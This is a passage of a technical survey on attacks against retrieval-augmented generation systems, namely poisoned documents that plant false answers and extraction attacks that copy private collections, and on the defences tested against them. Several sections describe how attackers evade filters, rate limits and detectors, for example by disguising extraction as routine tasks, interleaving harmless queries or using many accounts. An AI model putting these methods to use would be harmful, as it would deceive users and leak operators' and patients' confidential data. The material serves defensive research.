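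Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that need several facts, such as who designed the recalled headphones. No single genuine page contains all the facts needed, but an AuthChain text contains a complete false answer.

### Other changes to the answering step

*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes two methods, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, that keep the passages together and change how the model uses them. InstructRAG breaks the documents into individual claims and has the model explain how the relevant claims support its answer. AstuteRAG has the model write its own document from memory, then resolve any conflicts between that document and the retrieved ones.

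Zhou and colleagues compared these methods with RobustRAG and TrustRAG, again using Mistral Nemo 12B and one PoisonedRAG text per question. Each table cell lists figures for HotpotQA, NQ and MS-MARCO, in that order.

| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68%, 51%, 43% | 78%, 69%, 82% |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 27%, 9%, 9% | 54%, 57%, 72% |
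| InstructRAG | 59%, 40%, 36% | 73%, 65%, 83% |
| AstuteRAG | 24%, 10%, 16% | 76%, 72%, 84% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 13%, 11%, 12% | 78%, 69%, 82% |

RobustRAG lost 24 percentage points of accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several articles, and 10 to 12 points on the other sets. It also needs more computing. With five passages, the keyword version makes six model calls, one to read each passage and one to write the final reply. Munir and colleagues counted 31 to 36 calls per question with 50 fetched passages.

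How much accuracy falls depends on the settings and perhaps on the software. Munir and colleagues first measured 5% accuracy for RobustRAG on HotpotQA under attack. A smaller run with the same setting gave 53%, and they couldn't explain the difference. A better threshold for counting keywords raised accuracy to 67%, and the attack succeeded on 3% of 30 questions. Their version extracted keywords with a simpler method than the original.

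### Planted text that avoids the filters

Designers usually test a defence on attacks that existed before it. Munir and colleagues' reworded questions show how much can change when the attacker knows about a particular filter. Xu and colleagues found few other defence papers that test against such attackers, and name RobustRAG as one of the exceptions.

#### DenialRAG

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, August 2026) reports a broader comparison, testing five single-document attacks against five defences, with Contriever fetching five passages. The paper's own attack plants one short document that names the correct answer and explains it away as a mistake. Another is a plain instruction to give the false answer. One of the defences rewords the user's question before searching.

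The attacker doesn't know which defence is in use, so the test compares different styles of planted text, not attacks tailored to a particular filter. The table averages the published success rates over the three question sets and six models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.

| Attack | No defence | Reworded question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
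| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 53% | 49% | 30% | 50% | 19% | 31% |
| AuthChain | 67% | 64% | 40% | 44% | 19% | 40% |
| Plain instruction | 74% | 73% | 30% | 64% | 19% | 26% |
| CorruptRAG (AK) | 74% | 71% | 42% | 61% | 20% | 39% |
| DenialRAG | 76% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 18% | 47% |

Rewording the question did little because the planted document was still about the right subject. TrustRAG hardly affected the single PoisonedRAG text, although Zhou and colleagues had reported that it cut such attacks to 11–13%. Differences in models, prompts or software could explain the gap. The version of InstructRAG in this test adds sceptical instructions to the prompt, so its results may not apply to the full method.

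RobustRAG did best by a wide margin, cutting average attack success to 18–20% for all five attacks, even though their strength varies a lot without a defence. Some of those remaining successes may therefore have little to do with the planted text. Zhurekbay and colleagues count any mention of the false answer as a success, which can overcount, as it did for PoisonedRAG. The rate was higher on HotpotQA, where DenialRAG still succeeded on 10–42% of questions, depending on the model. The study doesn't report how much any of the defences reduced accuracy.

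The averages hide large differences between models. With AstuteRAG, the five attacks had success rates of 4–12% on GPT-5.2 but 31–77% on GPT-5-mini, where the defence made no difference for some combinations of attack and question set. InstructRAG kept DenialRAG's success rate to 19–28% on GPT-5.2 but hardly affected it on Mistral 7B (84–92%). Operators therefore need to retest a defence when they change the answering model.

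#### Several mild documents

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, September 2026) describes an attack that divides a false claim among five documents. Each document is mostly harmless, but a short part makes the claim seem a little more plausible. A reviewer who checks the documents one at a time might approve all of them.

They tested this in 108 configurations, combining two question sets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three database arrangements and two models, and used regression to estimate how much each choice changed the success rate. Fetching five passages instead of two raised the success rate by 7.6 percentage points, since more of the mild documents could appear together. A retriever that uses links between documents lowered it by 6.4 points compared with BM25. The success rate was 8.8 points higher with gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout, partly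 because gpt-oss-120b less often declined to answer.

Adding a clean second copy of the database lowered the attack's success rate by 8.4 points, because clean passages then filled more of the top search results. Poisoning the second copy as well added 11 points, which more than cancelled the benefit. An operator gains from a second source only if the attacker can't write to both.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that the attack is hard to detect, but their evidence comes from their own scoring formula. The formula gives the most points to sentences that state the false claim outright and fewer to commands and appeals to authority. They designed the documents to contain little of any of these, so low scores are unsurprising. They didn't run the attack against any published defence. RobustRAG might resist it fairly well, because weak hints can't reinforce one another when the model reads each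 document separately, but this hasn't been tested.

### Corrections, updates and minority views

Suppose the headphone shop extends its returns period to 30 days, and the manager uploads an announcement. The system fetches the announcement and four older pages that still give 14 days. RobustRAG's vote goes four to one for the old policy. ReliabilityRAG, which looks for a large set of passages that don't contradict one another, would probably also drop the announcement. Both methods guard against false claims by trusting the majority, so they also reject true claims that only a minority of passages support. A medical collection in which one new paper overturns several older ones would have the same problem.

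TrustRAG, AstuteRAG and the consistency check in TRIS compare documents with what the model learned in training. That works for settled facts, but a model trained before the manager's announcement has learned the old policy at best. TRIS makes an exception for documents that contain evidence of a legitimate update. This should let the announcement through, but an attacker can also invent such evidence.

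DenialRAG, which claims that the correct answer was always wrong, fooled GPT-5.5 with no defence on 31–44% of questions, depending on the question set. CorruptRAG, which claims that the answer has since changed, fooled it on 69–91%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check the first kind of claim against what it learned in training, but can't use that to tell whether something has changed since. They didn't test any of the defences with GPT-5.5.

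Most of the benchmark questions have stable answers, so the accuracy figures are little help in estimating how often a filter would reject a genuine update. Munir and colleagues also tried ten questions about events after the model's training. The consistency check kept all 50 honest passages because it couldn't assess any of them. It offered no protection against the planted texts, which the two other checks had to remove.

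A source record can show who had the authority to change the policy, which the text alone doesn't show. Xu and colleagues recommend that future defences use source records, a document's effect across many different questions, and its degree of influence on the answers, instead of looking for odd wording.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Some planted documents will get through, and the operator then has to find them. RAGForensics starts from an answer that someone has already recognised as wrong and looks for the stored passages responsible. Solanki and colleagues say it works in rounds, identifying more poisoned texts each time. Xu and colleagues list another method, *Who Taught the Lie?*, which gives each passage a responsibility score based on how the system retrieved it and how it relates to the answer.

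An operator could try to trace a wrong answer by asking the question again with one passage left out and seeing whether the answer changes. That works if a single document caused the error. But if five planted texts all claim that buyers have 90 days, removing any one of them leaves four, and the answer stays the same. Even deleting all five may not be enough, because the retriever then fetches the next five passages, which may include a sixth planted text.

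Tracing also depends on someone noticing the wrong answer. A customer who hears that the returns period is 90 days has no reason to complain until the shop refuses the return, perhaps weeks later. By then the attacker may have edited or deleted the document. The shop can still investigate if it saved the text of the chunks behind each answer at the time. With source records as well, it can find the same account's other uploads, but those records won't link documents that an attacker uploaded from different accounts.

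## Can extraction be recognised from a single question or answer?

An operator can limit extraction without recognising it by having the retriever fetch only what the asker is allowed to read. The software stores a list of permitted readers with each chunk and skips any chunk whose list doesn't include the asker. If the headphone shop did this, a customer asking about night shifts couldn't get the staff note, however they worded the question. A thief with a stolen login could copy only what the account's owner could read.

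Reading permissions do not prevent extraction where every customer may query the whole collection. Suppose the shop sells repair businesses access to an assistant that draws on 10,000 troubleshooting guides. Each subscriber may read any guide, and the shop objects only if one of them copies them all. Song and colleagues designed GRASP, their attack on knowledge stored as graphs, for someone with legitimate access, such as a malicious insider or an authorised outside user. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, advise operators to keep their most confidential material, such as trade-secret algorithms, out of RAG systems because useful answers inevitably disclose some of the collection's contents.

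The shop would therefore have to tell copying from ordinary use. It can often recognise a question that openly asks for a copy, or an answer that repeats stored text word for word. But an ordinary question with a paraphrased answer looks the same whether the asker wants help with a broken pair of headphones or plans to ask 5,000 more questions.

### Four defences against the same six attacks

Qi and colleagues tested their six extraction attacks against four defences:

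- Intent classifier: a language model reads each question and decides whether the asker is trying to extract documents. If so, the system rejects the question before fetching anything.
- Minimum similarity: the retriever returns a chunk only if it ranks in the top k and its similarity to the question exceeds a threshold.
- System instruction: the operator's standing instructions forbid the model to reveal raw or private text from the passages.
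- Forced summary: the prompt tells the model to summarise the passages and include only what the question requires.

The classifier blocked most of the questions from the five attacks that use a copying command, but it didn't work against IKEA's ordinary-looking questions. It uses only the wording of the question, and IKEA's wording doesn't reveal what the asker will do with the answer. Similarly, the system instruction reduced copying by most of the attacks, but IKEA seldom triggered a refusal.

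The other two defences don't depend on the asker's intent. A similarity threshold reduces how much the retriever fetches, and requiring the model to summarise reduces how much of that text it repeats. The table shows both effects on the Vietnamese medical collection, with copying again measured by ROUGE-L.

| Attack | New items: no defence | New items: threshold | New items: summary | Copying: no defence | Copying: threshold | Copying: summary |
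| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.2 |
| DGEA | 39.5% | 19.5% | 41.0% | 99.0 | 100.0 | 12.9 |
| IKEA | 24.2% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Summaries worked less well on the Chinese collection, where the copying score for random tokens fell only from 60.7 to 36.1. Even a one-line summary can reveal that a named customer got a refund after threatening to sue.

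An operator can also rewrite the whole collection in advance so that the original wording can't be copied. In a smaller test on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections, a rewriting method called SAGE reduced leakage more than the summaries or the system instruction did. But Qi and colleagues estimate that rewriting 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. The rewritten text also keeps most of the meaning, because the assistant still has to answer questions from it.

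#### What a higher threshold costs honest users

DGEA's tuned queries don't closely match anything in the collection. On the HealthCareMagic texts, most of the chunks they fetched had similarity scores around 0.2. Scores centred on 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreakRAG, which write their queries as natural sentences.

A threshold of 0 removed nothing, because nearly every score was above it. At 0.3, DGEA and the three random attacks fetched far fewer new items, while IKEA and CopyBreakRAG lost much less. The threshold had to reach 0.5 or 0.7 before nearly all the attacks fetched almost nothing.

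Honest questions often have middling scores too. Qi and colleagues report that recall, the share of relevant documents that the retriever finds, falls sharply as the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.7. In the shop, a question about returning opened headphones scores 0.8 against the returns policy and passes either threshold. A customer who writes "these hurt my ears, can I send them back?" might score 0.55 against the same policy. At 0.7 the system would fetch nothing and couldn't answer. The higher threshold would most affect people who don't know the shop's vocabulary.

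Attackers can also partly offset a threshold by varying their queries. Averaged over the benchmark's four main collections, the threshold cut the share of new items in the random-embedding attack from 56.9% to 28.7%. The share rose to 36.8% when Qi and colleagues made each query differ from earlier ones.

### Extraction presented as routine work

GRASP, an attack that disguises extraction as a sorting task, shows that a classifier can infer little from the absence of an obvious copying command. Song and colleagues first tried six older extraction prompts on a graph of Enron emails. With a standing instruction against disclosing the graph, GPT-4o-mini refused at least 99.7% of attempts with five of the prompts and 30% with the sixth. The same instruction lowered GRASP's F1 score only from 66.1 to 65.6.

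They then tried other defences on a local copy of the system, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. Two were commercial products: OpenAI's Moderation API, which looks for harmful content, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which they set up to refuse graph extraction as a forbidden topic.

| Defence | Attack questions blocked | GRASP's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 66.1 |
| Small classifier trained on extraction prompts | 25.9% | 48.2 |
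| GPT-4o-mini as a judge of intent | 19.4% | 51.8 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0% | 65.2 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 61.3% | 47.1 |
| Minimum similarity between record and question | Not applicable | 42.9 |
| Masking of names, email addresses and account names | Not applicable | 40.5 |
| Decoy fields, with the instruction against disclosure | Not applicable | 14.5 |

The small classifier scored 100% on its validation data but missed about three-quarters of GRASP's questions. Its examples of extraction came from four of the older prompts, so it had learned to recognise those prompts. High accuracy on known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones.

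Bedrock blocked more than twice as many questions as the trained classifier, but GRASP scored almost the same against both. GRASP asks ten questions per target. About four would get past a filter that blocks 61%, and the attack does nearly as well with three questions as with ten. Song and colleagues also deleted the two lines that assign the model a role, because those lines would have set off Bedrock's prompt injection filter. A real attacker who can test questions against the filter could find a similar edit.

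The two retrieval filters did better because they removed records or names before the model received them. Song and colleagues tuned both so that the quality of answers to honest questions fell by less than 7%. That limits how strict the filters can be, since the assistant must fetch Dana's records to answer an honest question about Dana's duties.

#### Decoy fields

Decoy fields did far better than the other defences by giving the attacker false records to copy. Microsoft's GraphRAG software gives the model a table of relations, with one column for each relation's source and another for its destination. The defence adds two columns of false names labelled as entities. The model also has a standing instruction that these columns are for internal use and must not appear in answers.

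When a question is honest, the model mostly follows the instruction and uses the true columns. An extraction prompt asks for entities and tries to override the standing instructions, so the model tends to copy from the columns with "entity" in their names. If the shop's true record shows that Dana approves large refunds, the decoy columns might name Lee and the courier contract, and the attacker would record that Lee approves the courier contract.

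Decoys reduced GRASP's score from 66.1 to 14.5 with GPT-4o-mini and from 75.4 to 27.4 with Qwen3 30B. Answers to 200 legitimate questions were about as good as before. With Qwen3, GRASP still recovered 58.4% of the real relations. The decoys mainly lowered its precision, to 18.0%, by adding between four and five false relations for every true one. That ruins the output for someone who wants to copy the graph, but someone who can check a few names against another source can still pick out the true ones.

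Song and colleagues also gave every record the same ID number, which interferes with GRASP's method of keeping records apart. With both changes, precision against Qwen3 fell to 9.1% and recall to 52.9%. They tested these defences only on attacks that weren't designed to get around them. An attacker who knew about the decoys could ask for the true columns by name, and might find those names in the software's public code.

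### Why general safety filters miss extraction

Coşğun and colleagues tested SNAPRAG against Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The guard checked each prompt, including the fetched documents, before the answering model received it, and then checked the answer. A blocked question still counted towards the attacker's limit of 1,000 or 2,000 questions.

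| Collection | Questions | Blocked | Recovered without the guard | Recovered with the guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 2,000 | 40.8% | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Biomedical | 2,000 | 16.7% | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Neural Bridge | 2,000 | 10.8% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| TREC-COVID | 1,000 | 6.7% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SciDocs | 1,000 | 1.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

SNAPRAG added the same copying command to every question, so the command can't explain why the guard blocked 40.8% of questions on one collection and 1.2% on another. The guard probably reacted mainly to the rest of the prompt, such as a fetched passage about violence or a string of altered tokens. If fetched passages caused many of the blocks, the guard would also block honest questions about the same subjects. OpenAI's Moderation API, which also filters harmful content, blocked none of GRASP's questions. A model that repeats a returns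 policy produces nothing harmful for such a filter to block.

On the Wikipedia collection, the guard blocked 816 of 2,000 questions and let 1,184 through. With those 1,184, SNAPRAG recovered 50.7% of the collection, about the same as the 50.6% it recovered with 1,000 questions and no guard. The guard therefore mostly increased the number of questions the attacker had to ask. It made little difference to RAG-Thief, which recovered 55.9% of the collection with the guard and 56.2% without it.

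### Marking the text and watching for the marks

Comparing the wording of each answer with the fetched passages can catch copying, but an attacker can avoid a match by having the model spell the text backwards or encode it. Comparing meaning doesn't help either, because a good answer to a legitimate question also has the same meaning as the passages it draws on.

CanaryRAG, which Xie and colleagues published in April 2026, looks for canary tokens instead. The name comes from "stack canaries", values that programmers place in a computer's memory so that a change to them reveals certain attacks. CanaryRAG handles a question in four steps:

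1. The retriever fetches chunks as usual, and the software inserts random strings of characters at the start of their sentences. These are the markers. The stored documents don't change.
2. The model writes its answer from the marked text. The markers have no meaning and no bearing on the question, so a normal answer leaves them out. An answer that copies the passages tends to copy the markers too.
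3. The software holds the answer back in short pieces. It joins each new piece to the previous one and searches the pair for markers, then releases the earlier piece only if it finds none. If a six-token marker has two tokens at the end of one piece and four at the start of the next, the search still finds it in the pair.
4. In parallel, a small model receives one of the marked chunks and the user's question, wrapped in an instruction to reproduce the chunk. The user never sees this second answer. It should contain the markers, and the system raises an alarm if more than one is missing.

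The parallel run catches attackers who know about the markers. Suppose someone asks for a full copy of the passages without any random-looking characters. The visible answer contains no markers, so it passes the third step. But the second model receives the same request and probably leaves out the markers too, which sets off the alarm.

Xie and colleagues tested this on a collection of exchanges between patients and doctors. Without the parallel run, CanaryRAG detected 98.2% of plain extraction attempts, 51.8% of those that suppressed the markers and 23.4% of those that disguised the output. The parallel run raised these rates to 99.2%, 94.1% and 95.6%. In the last two types of attempt, the attackers also hid their request behind a harmless first task, hoping that the second model would reproduce the markers before reaching the request.

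#### How much the attackers recovered

The main comparison used three collections of 500 chunks each and allowed up to 1,500 attempts per attack. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about the patients' exchanges, Qwen3-8B about Wikipedia and Llama 3.2 3B about the biomedical set. The attackers knew each collection's subject, started with ten questions about it and could continue after an alarm. A chunk counted as recovered only if the copy closely matched it in wording and meaning.

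| Collection and attack | No defence | Summaries | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients, PirateRAG | 97.4% | 76.0% | 50.2% | 1.6% |
| Patients, RAG-Thief | 73.4% | 65.4% | 37.8% | 2.4% |
| Wikipedia, PirateRAG | 78.4% | 67.0% | 42.4% | 5.4% |
| Wikipedia, RAG-Thief | 49.6% | 10.4% | 37.0% | 8.8% |
| Biomedical, PirateRAG | 71.0% | 43.0% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
| Biomedical, RAG-Thief | 63.4% | 29.4% | 38.0% | 0.2% |

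On average, CanaryRAG reduced recovery to about 4% of the undefended level. For attackers who tried to avoid the markers, Xie and colleagues report only detection rates, not recovery. At a detection rate of 94.1%, about 88 of 1,500 questions would go undetected, so an operator who lets flagged users continue could lose more than the table shows.

RAGFort, a 2025 defence, tries to reduce leakage without identifying the attacker. It adjusts the embeddings to separate topics more sharply, so that a question about one subject is less likely to fetch chunks about another. It also constrains the model as it writes, to limit sensitive detail in the answer. In this test it reduced recovery to 60% of the undefended level on average, compared with 67% for summaries, though summaries did better in three of the six cases. The designers of a competing defence ran the test, and they may not have found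 RAGFort's best settings.

#### False alarms and cost

CanaryRAG flagged 0.08–0.15% of questions from honest users, depending on the collection, and answer quality barely changed. It used 1.9 times as much computing in total as an undefended system, compared with 3.25 times for RAGFort and 4.8 times for summaries. RAGFort also requires training for each collection and new embeddings for every document. Because CanaryRAG's second model runs in parallel, users waited about as long as before, but the operator still has to provide the extra computing.

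The false-alarm rate would probably be higher for assistants whose users need exact quotations. A customer who asks for the exact wording of a warranty clause wants the model to copy the passage, and the copy may include a marker. Xie and colleagues assume that legitimate quotations usually come from public documents that need no protection. The shop could leave its public pages unmarked if someone keeps track of which pages are public.

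#### Paraphrased leaks

CanaryRAG has more trouble detecting leaks like those IKEA and RAGCrawler cause. When the model answers an ordinary question in its own words, it correctly leaves the markers out. The parallel run also misses the leak, because an ordinary question contains no instruction that would stop the second model from reproducing the markers. Both checks pass even if the answer reveals every fact in the chunk.

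Xie and colleagues respond that paraphrase doesn't help an attacker rebuild the collection, because it loses detail and the attacker can't tell a faithful summary from something the model invented. They left IKEA out of their tests because its output is less faithful to the original text. They say their tests of disguised output did include requests to paraphrase, but an explicit request also affects the parallel run, which gives the system something to detect.

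Their argument is convincing for a novel or a technical manual, where the exact text matters. It is weaker for the shop's troubleshooting guides, because Yao and colleagues' substitute assistants could answer many test questions from paraphrases alone. It fails for the addiction clinic, where even one paraphrased sentence about a patient is a serious leak. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that CanaryRAG aims to prevent large-scale copying and doesn't guarantee the privacy of any single fact.

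### Most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile sessions while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In a million sessions, the results would be:

| | Hostile sessions | Honest sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |

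The operator gets roughly 100 false alarms about honest customers for each true one. Staff who investigated every alarm might well stop taking them seriously.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one session in 100 were hostile, the same detector would raise 9,900 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. If one in 10,000 were hostile, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. Showing that a detector is that reliable takes a large test. Even if it raised no false alarms in 30,000 honest sessions, the operator could be only about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%.

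CanaryRAG's false-alarm rate of 0.08–0.15%, which seems close to that, applies to single questions. If the errors are independent, an honest user who asks ten questions has a 0.8–1.5% chance of setting off at least one alarm. In a million ten-question sessions, roughly 8,000 to 15,000 would set off false alarms, while at most 100 would be hostile.

How much this matters depends on what the operator does after an alarm. CanaryRAG stops the answer, so an honest user would lose about one answer in 670 to 1,250 and could reword the question. Most businesses could accept that loss without investigating anyone. Closing accounts after a single alarm would be much worse, because nearly all the people affected would be honest. Waiting for several alarms from the same account would protect most honest users, but an attacker who asks only ordinary questions might never set off enough.

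## Do rate limits and query budgets stop systematic probing?

Limits on the number of questions slow copying, but an attacker with enough time or accounts can get past most of them. These limits do very little to protect a single patient or employee, because an attacker can learn about one record with a few questions. Differential privacy can limit what any number of questions reveals, but it makes the answers considerably worse.

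### What an operator can count

Suppose the headphone shop wants to stop a subscriber from copying its 10,000 troubleshooting guides. It could limit any of these:

- Questions per minute, so that a program can't send thousands at once.
- Questions per account, either per day or over the account's lifetime.
- Repeated questions, by blocking one that closely resembles another recent one.
- Uses of each guide, by withdrawing a guide after it has contributed to a set number of answers, whoever asked for them.

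The coverage formula for random fetching gives about 1,386 questions to copy half of the guides, if each question fetches five. The table shows the time needed to copy half of this collection and half of a collection of a million.

| Limit | Half of 10,000 (1,386 questions) | Half of a million (about 139,000 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 a minute | 2.3 hours | 9.6 days |
| 100 a day, one account | 14 days | 3.8 years |
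| 100 a day, ten accounts | 1.4 days | 139 days |
| 100 a day, 100 accounts | Less than a day | 14 days |

Real attacks need more questions than random fetching. If the shop's attacker needed three to seven times as many, as SNAPRAG did on its small test collections, one account asking 100 questions a day would take six weeks to three months.

A limit of 10 questions a minute might not slow SNAPRAG. Coşğun and colleagues measured how long the attacker's computer takes to write each question. The median was about 23 seconds with settings close to the defaults and 8.6 seconds in the fastest test, or about seven questions a minute. An attacker could use more computers to write questions faster. The per-minute limit mainly protects the operator's servers from overload.

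Charging for questions doesn't deter much either. Yao and colleagues cite a price of $20 per 1,000 requests for Google's Vertex AI Search, so 1,386 questions would cost about $28 and 139,000 would cost about $2,800. In their tests, the language model that RAGCrawler uses added only 33 to 53 cents per collection.

Daily and lifetime limits are more of an obstacle, but only if accounts are hard to get. A contractor at a company usually has one login and can't easily create more. A public chatbot without logins can count a user's questions only by something like a browser cookie or a network address, and an attacker can change both. Requiring a phone number or a payment card makes each extra account more expensive.

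Strict limits also inconvenience honest customers. If six mechanics at a repair workshop share a login and each asks 20 questions a day, they exceed a daily limit of 100. A lifetime limit of 500 would lock them out in their first week.

A query limit that prevents bulk copying still leaves individual records exposed. GRASP, the attack on knowledge stored as graphs, uses at most ten questions per person by default. MEntA uses five to test whether a document is in the collection. An attacker limited to 100 questions a day could therefore investigate ten people or test for 20 documents.

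### A direct test of rate and repetition limits

Song and colleagues tested GRASP against two limits at once. The system allowed each user 10 questions a minute, which they consider strict because commercial services often allow far more. It also blocked a question if its Jaccard similarity to another question within a window of five was above 0.8. For two questions with word sets A and B, that similarity is

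J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two together. Two questions of ten different words each that differ in one word share 9 of 11, or 0.82, so the system would block one of them. If they differ in two words, they share 8 of 12, or 0.67, and both get through. The rule could also block an honest customer who asks the same thing about two headphone models.

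GRASP's attacker stayed within the rate limit and put harmless questions between the hostile ones. The attack's F1 score fell only from 66.1 to 65.2. Precision rose slightly, from 63.5% to 63.9%, and recall fell from 68.9% to 66.5%. The attacker can save the answers and combine them later, so the hostile questions don't have to be consecutive. Song and colleagues conclude that such limits mainly delay the attack.

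An attacker could keep any two hostile questions from falling within the same window of five by sending four harmless questions after each hostile one. This would add only a short delay. The attacker could still send two hostile questions a minute, so a target that needs ten hostile questions would take five minutes. Investigating all 50 people and things in the experiment would take a little over four hours.

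Song and colleagues simulated this on the same local system as their filter tests, with Enron emails and GPT-4o-mini. They did not attack a real service, partly for ethical reasons and partly because they couldn't have checked the results against the real graph. The test also suited GRASP, because its limit of ten questions per target equals one minute's allowance and there was no daily or lifetime cap. The result is good evidence that a loose limit over a short window fails against a patient attacker, but it doesn't show what a cap of 20 questions a month would do.

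A lifetime cap would matter more if the attacker wanted to explore outwards from a target. Song and colleagues also tested this by using the entities GRASP had found as new targets, then doing the same with their neighbours. Starting from 50 targets, the attack recovered 2,754 real relations at the second step and 23,916 at the third, although its F1 score fell to 52.5 and then 33.8 as errors accumulated. Each new target can require up to ten more questions, so expanding on this scale would quickly use up a lifetime cap.

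### Watching a user's whole history

Yao and colleagues argue that defences fail against RAGCrawler because they examine each question alone. RAGCrawler chooses its questions to fill gaps left by earlier answers, so each question is ordinary and the hostile pattern appears only in the sequence of questions.

Their tests support the first part of this argument. A language model that judged the intent of each question flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's. They also had a system rewrite incoming questions, which is meant to clarify them and remove hostile wording. With Llama 3.1 8B answering, the rewriting raised RAGCrawler's average coverage from 69% to 74% and RAG-Thief's from 15% to 58%. RAG-Thief gained more because the rewriting removed its obvious copying command and left a question that the system would answer.

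Blocking repeated questions wouldn't help much against RAGCrawler, which avoids wasting its query budget by discarding any new question that is too similar to an earlier one. Attacks that add the same copying command to every question are easier to recognise over time. Even if the rest of the wording changes, a monitor could detect that an account has sent the same 40-word instruction 300 times.

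#### Adding up weak signals

A detector that misses nearly every hostile question can still be useful if the system counts each user's flags. Suppose it flags 1.07% of an attacker's questions, the rate Yao and colleagues measured, and 0.1% of an honest user's, a rate invented for this example. After 1,000 questions, the attacker has about 11 flags on average and the honest user has one. If the flags are independent, an alarm at five flags would catch about 98% of attackers and 0.4% of honest users.

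The attacker can defeat this by sending 100 questions from each of ten accounts. Each account then averages about one flag, and the chance that any of the ten reaches five is about 5%. If honest users' questions were also flagged about 1% of the time, counting flags wouldn't work even against a single account.

An operator could also count how much of the collection each account has fetched, since its logs contain the exact figure, which an attacker has to guess. In the shop's collection of 10,000 guides, 100 random questions would fetch about 488 different ones. A technician who asks 100 questions about one product line might keep fetching the same 60. But a technician who repairs every model could fetch nearly as many guides as an attacker, and an attacker interested in one product would look like a technician who specializes in it.

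Coverage might also help link accounts run by the same attacker. Honest customers tend to ask about the same common faults, while ten accounts working from one plan would avoid guides the others had already covered. Unusually little overlap between busy accounts would be suspicious. This is an inference from how the attacks avoid repeats, and an attacker could hide the pattern by adding popular questions.

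#### Query provenance

Yao and colleagues recommend query provenance analysis, which looks at how questions relate to one another. The idea comes from intrusion detection, and they cite HOLMES and Unicorn, two systems that look for long-running break-ins by connecting events on a computer network. In a RAG system, a monitor might record which earlier answer each question seems to draw on and look for an account that keeps moving from one gap to the next.

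They didn't test this against RAGCrawler, but they call such a test a valuable next step. They cite *Query Provenance Analysis* (2025), by Shaofei Li, Ziqi Zhang and colleagues, which proposes the method as a defence against other attacks that rely on repeated queries. Five of its six authors also worked on RAGCrawler, so an independent test would be especially useful.

Systematic probing is older than RAG. In 2019, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published PRADA, a defence against model stealing, in which an attacker copies a neural network by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. A detector designed for that purpose would need new tests on RAG systems, where attackers can probe with ordinary sentences about ordinary subjects.

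Research on detecting RAG extraction is new. Xie and colleagues describe their April 2026 paper as the first systematic study of detection-based defences, and their CanaryRAG checks one answer at a time. Song and Yao and their colleagues didn't test on real customers' traffic, so their results can't show how many honest specialists, trainers or new employees a history monitor would mistake for attackers.

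### Differential privacy over many answers

Differential privacy doesn't require the operator to identify an attacker, because its limit applies to everyone who asks.

For the addiction clinic, let D be the collection with a particular patient's letter and D′ the same collection without it. A system M meets the definition if, for every possible set of outputs S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

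and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The term δ is a small extra allowance. Without it, an epsilon of 1 means that the letter can make any output at most 2.7 times as likely. An epsilon of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000.

This also limits membership inference. Zhang shows, again without δ, that at an epsilon of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can find more than 2.7% of the documents that are present. Raising epsilon to 10 raises that limit to 99.995%, so the guarantee barely restricts such tests.

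#### Making one answer private

DPSparseVoteRAG, a method by Koga and colleagues, divides the fetched documents randomly into groups. The model proposes the next word of the answer from each group separately, and the system adds random noise when it chooses among the proposals. Each document is in only one group, so it can change only one proposal, and the noise can hide that change.

Each word chosen this way uses up some of the privacy budget. To save budget, the system first runs a noisy check on whether the groups agree with the word the model would have chosen without any documents. If they do, it uses that word. Words like "the" and "of" therefore use little of the budget, which leaves most of it for facts from the collection.

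According to Zhang, DPSparseVoteRAG gave better answers than a model with no documents mostly when epsilon was at least 10 per answer. DP-KSA did so when epsilon was about 2 or higher. It releases only the words that many separate answers share and writes the final answer from those keywords.

Song and colleagues tested Privacy-Aware Decoding, a related approach that adds noise to the scores the model gives each possible next word. With Qwen3 30B, it reduced GRASP's F1 score from 75.4 to 70.0 and the quality of ordinary answers by 13.8%. More noise hindered GRASP further but made ordinary answers much worse.

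#### Why the total grows

These guarantees cover one answer, but an attacker can ask for more. The basic composition rule adds the epsilons together:

total ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

At an epsilon of 1 per answer, adding the epsilons gives a total of 100 after 100 answers. A more precise calculation lowers the total to about 83.5, with a total δ of one in a million, but that is still far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. At 2 per answer, the same calculation gives 199.6 instead of 200. Under simple addition, keeping the total at 10 over 100 answers would allow only 0.1 per answer, far less than DPSparseVoteRAG or DP-KSA needed to be useful.

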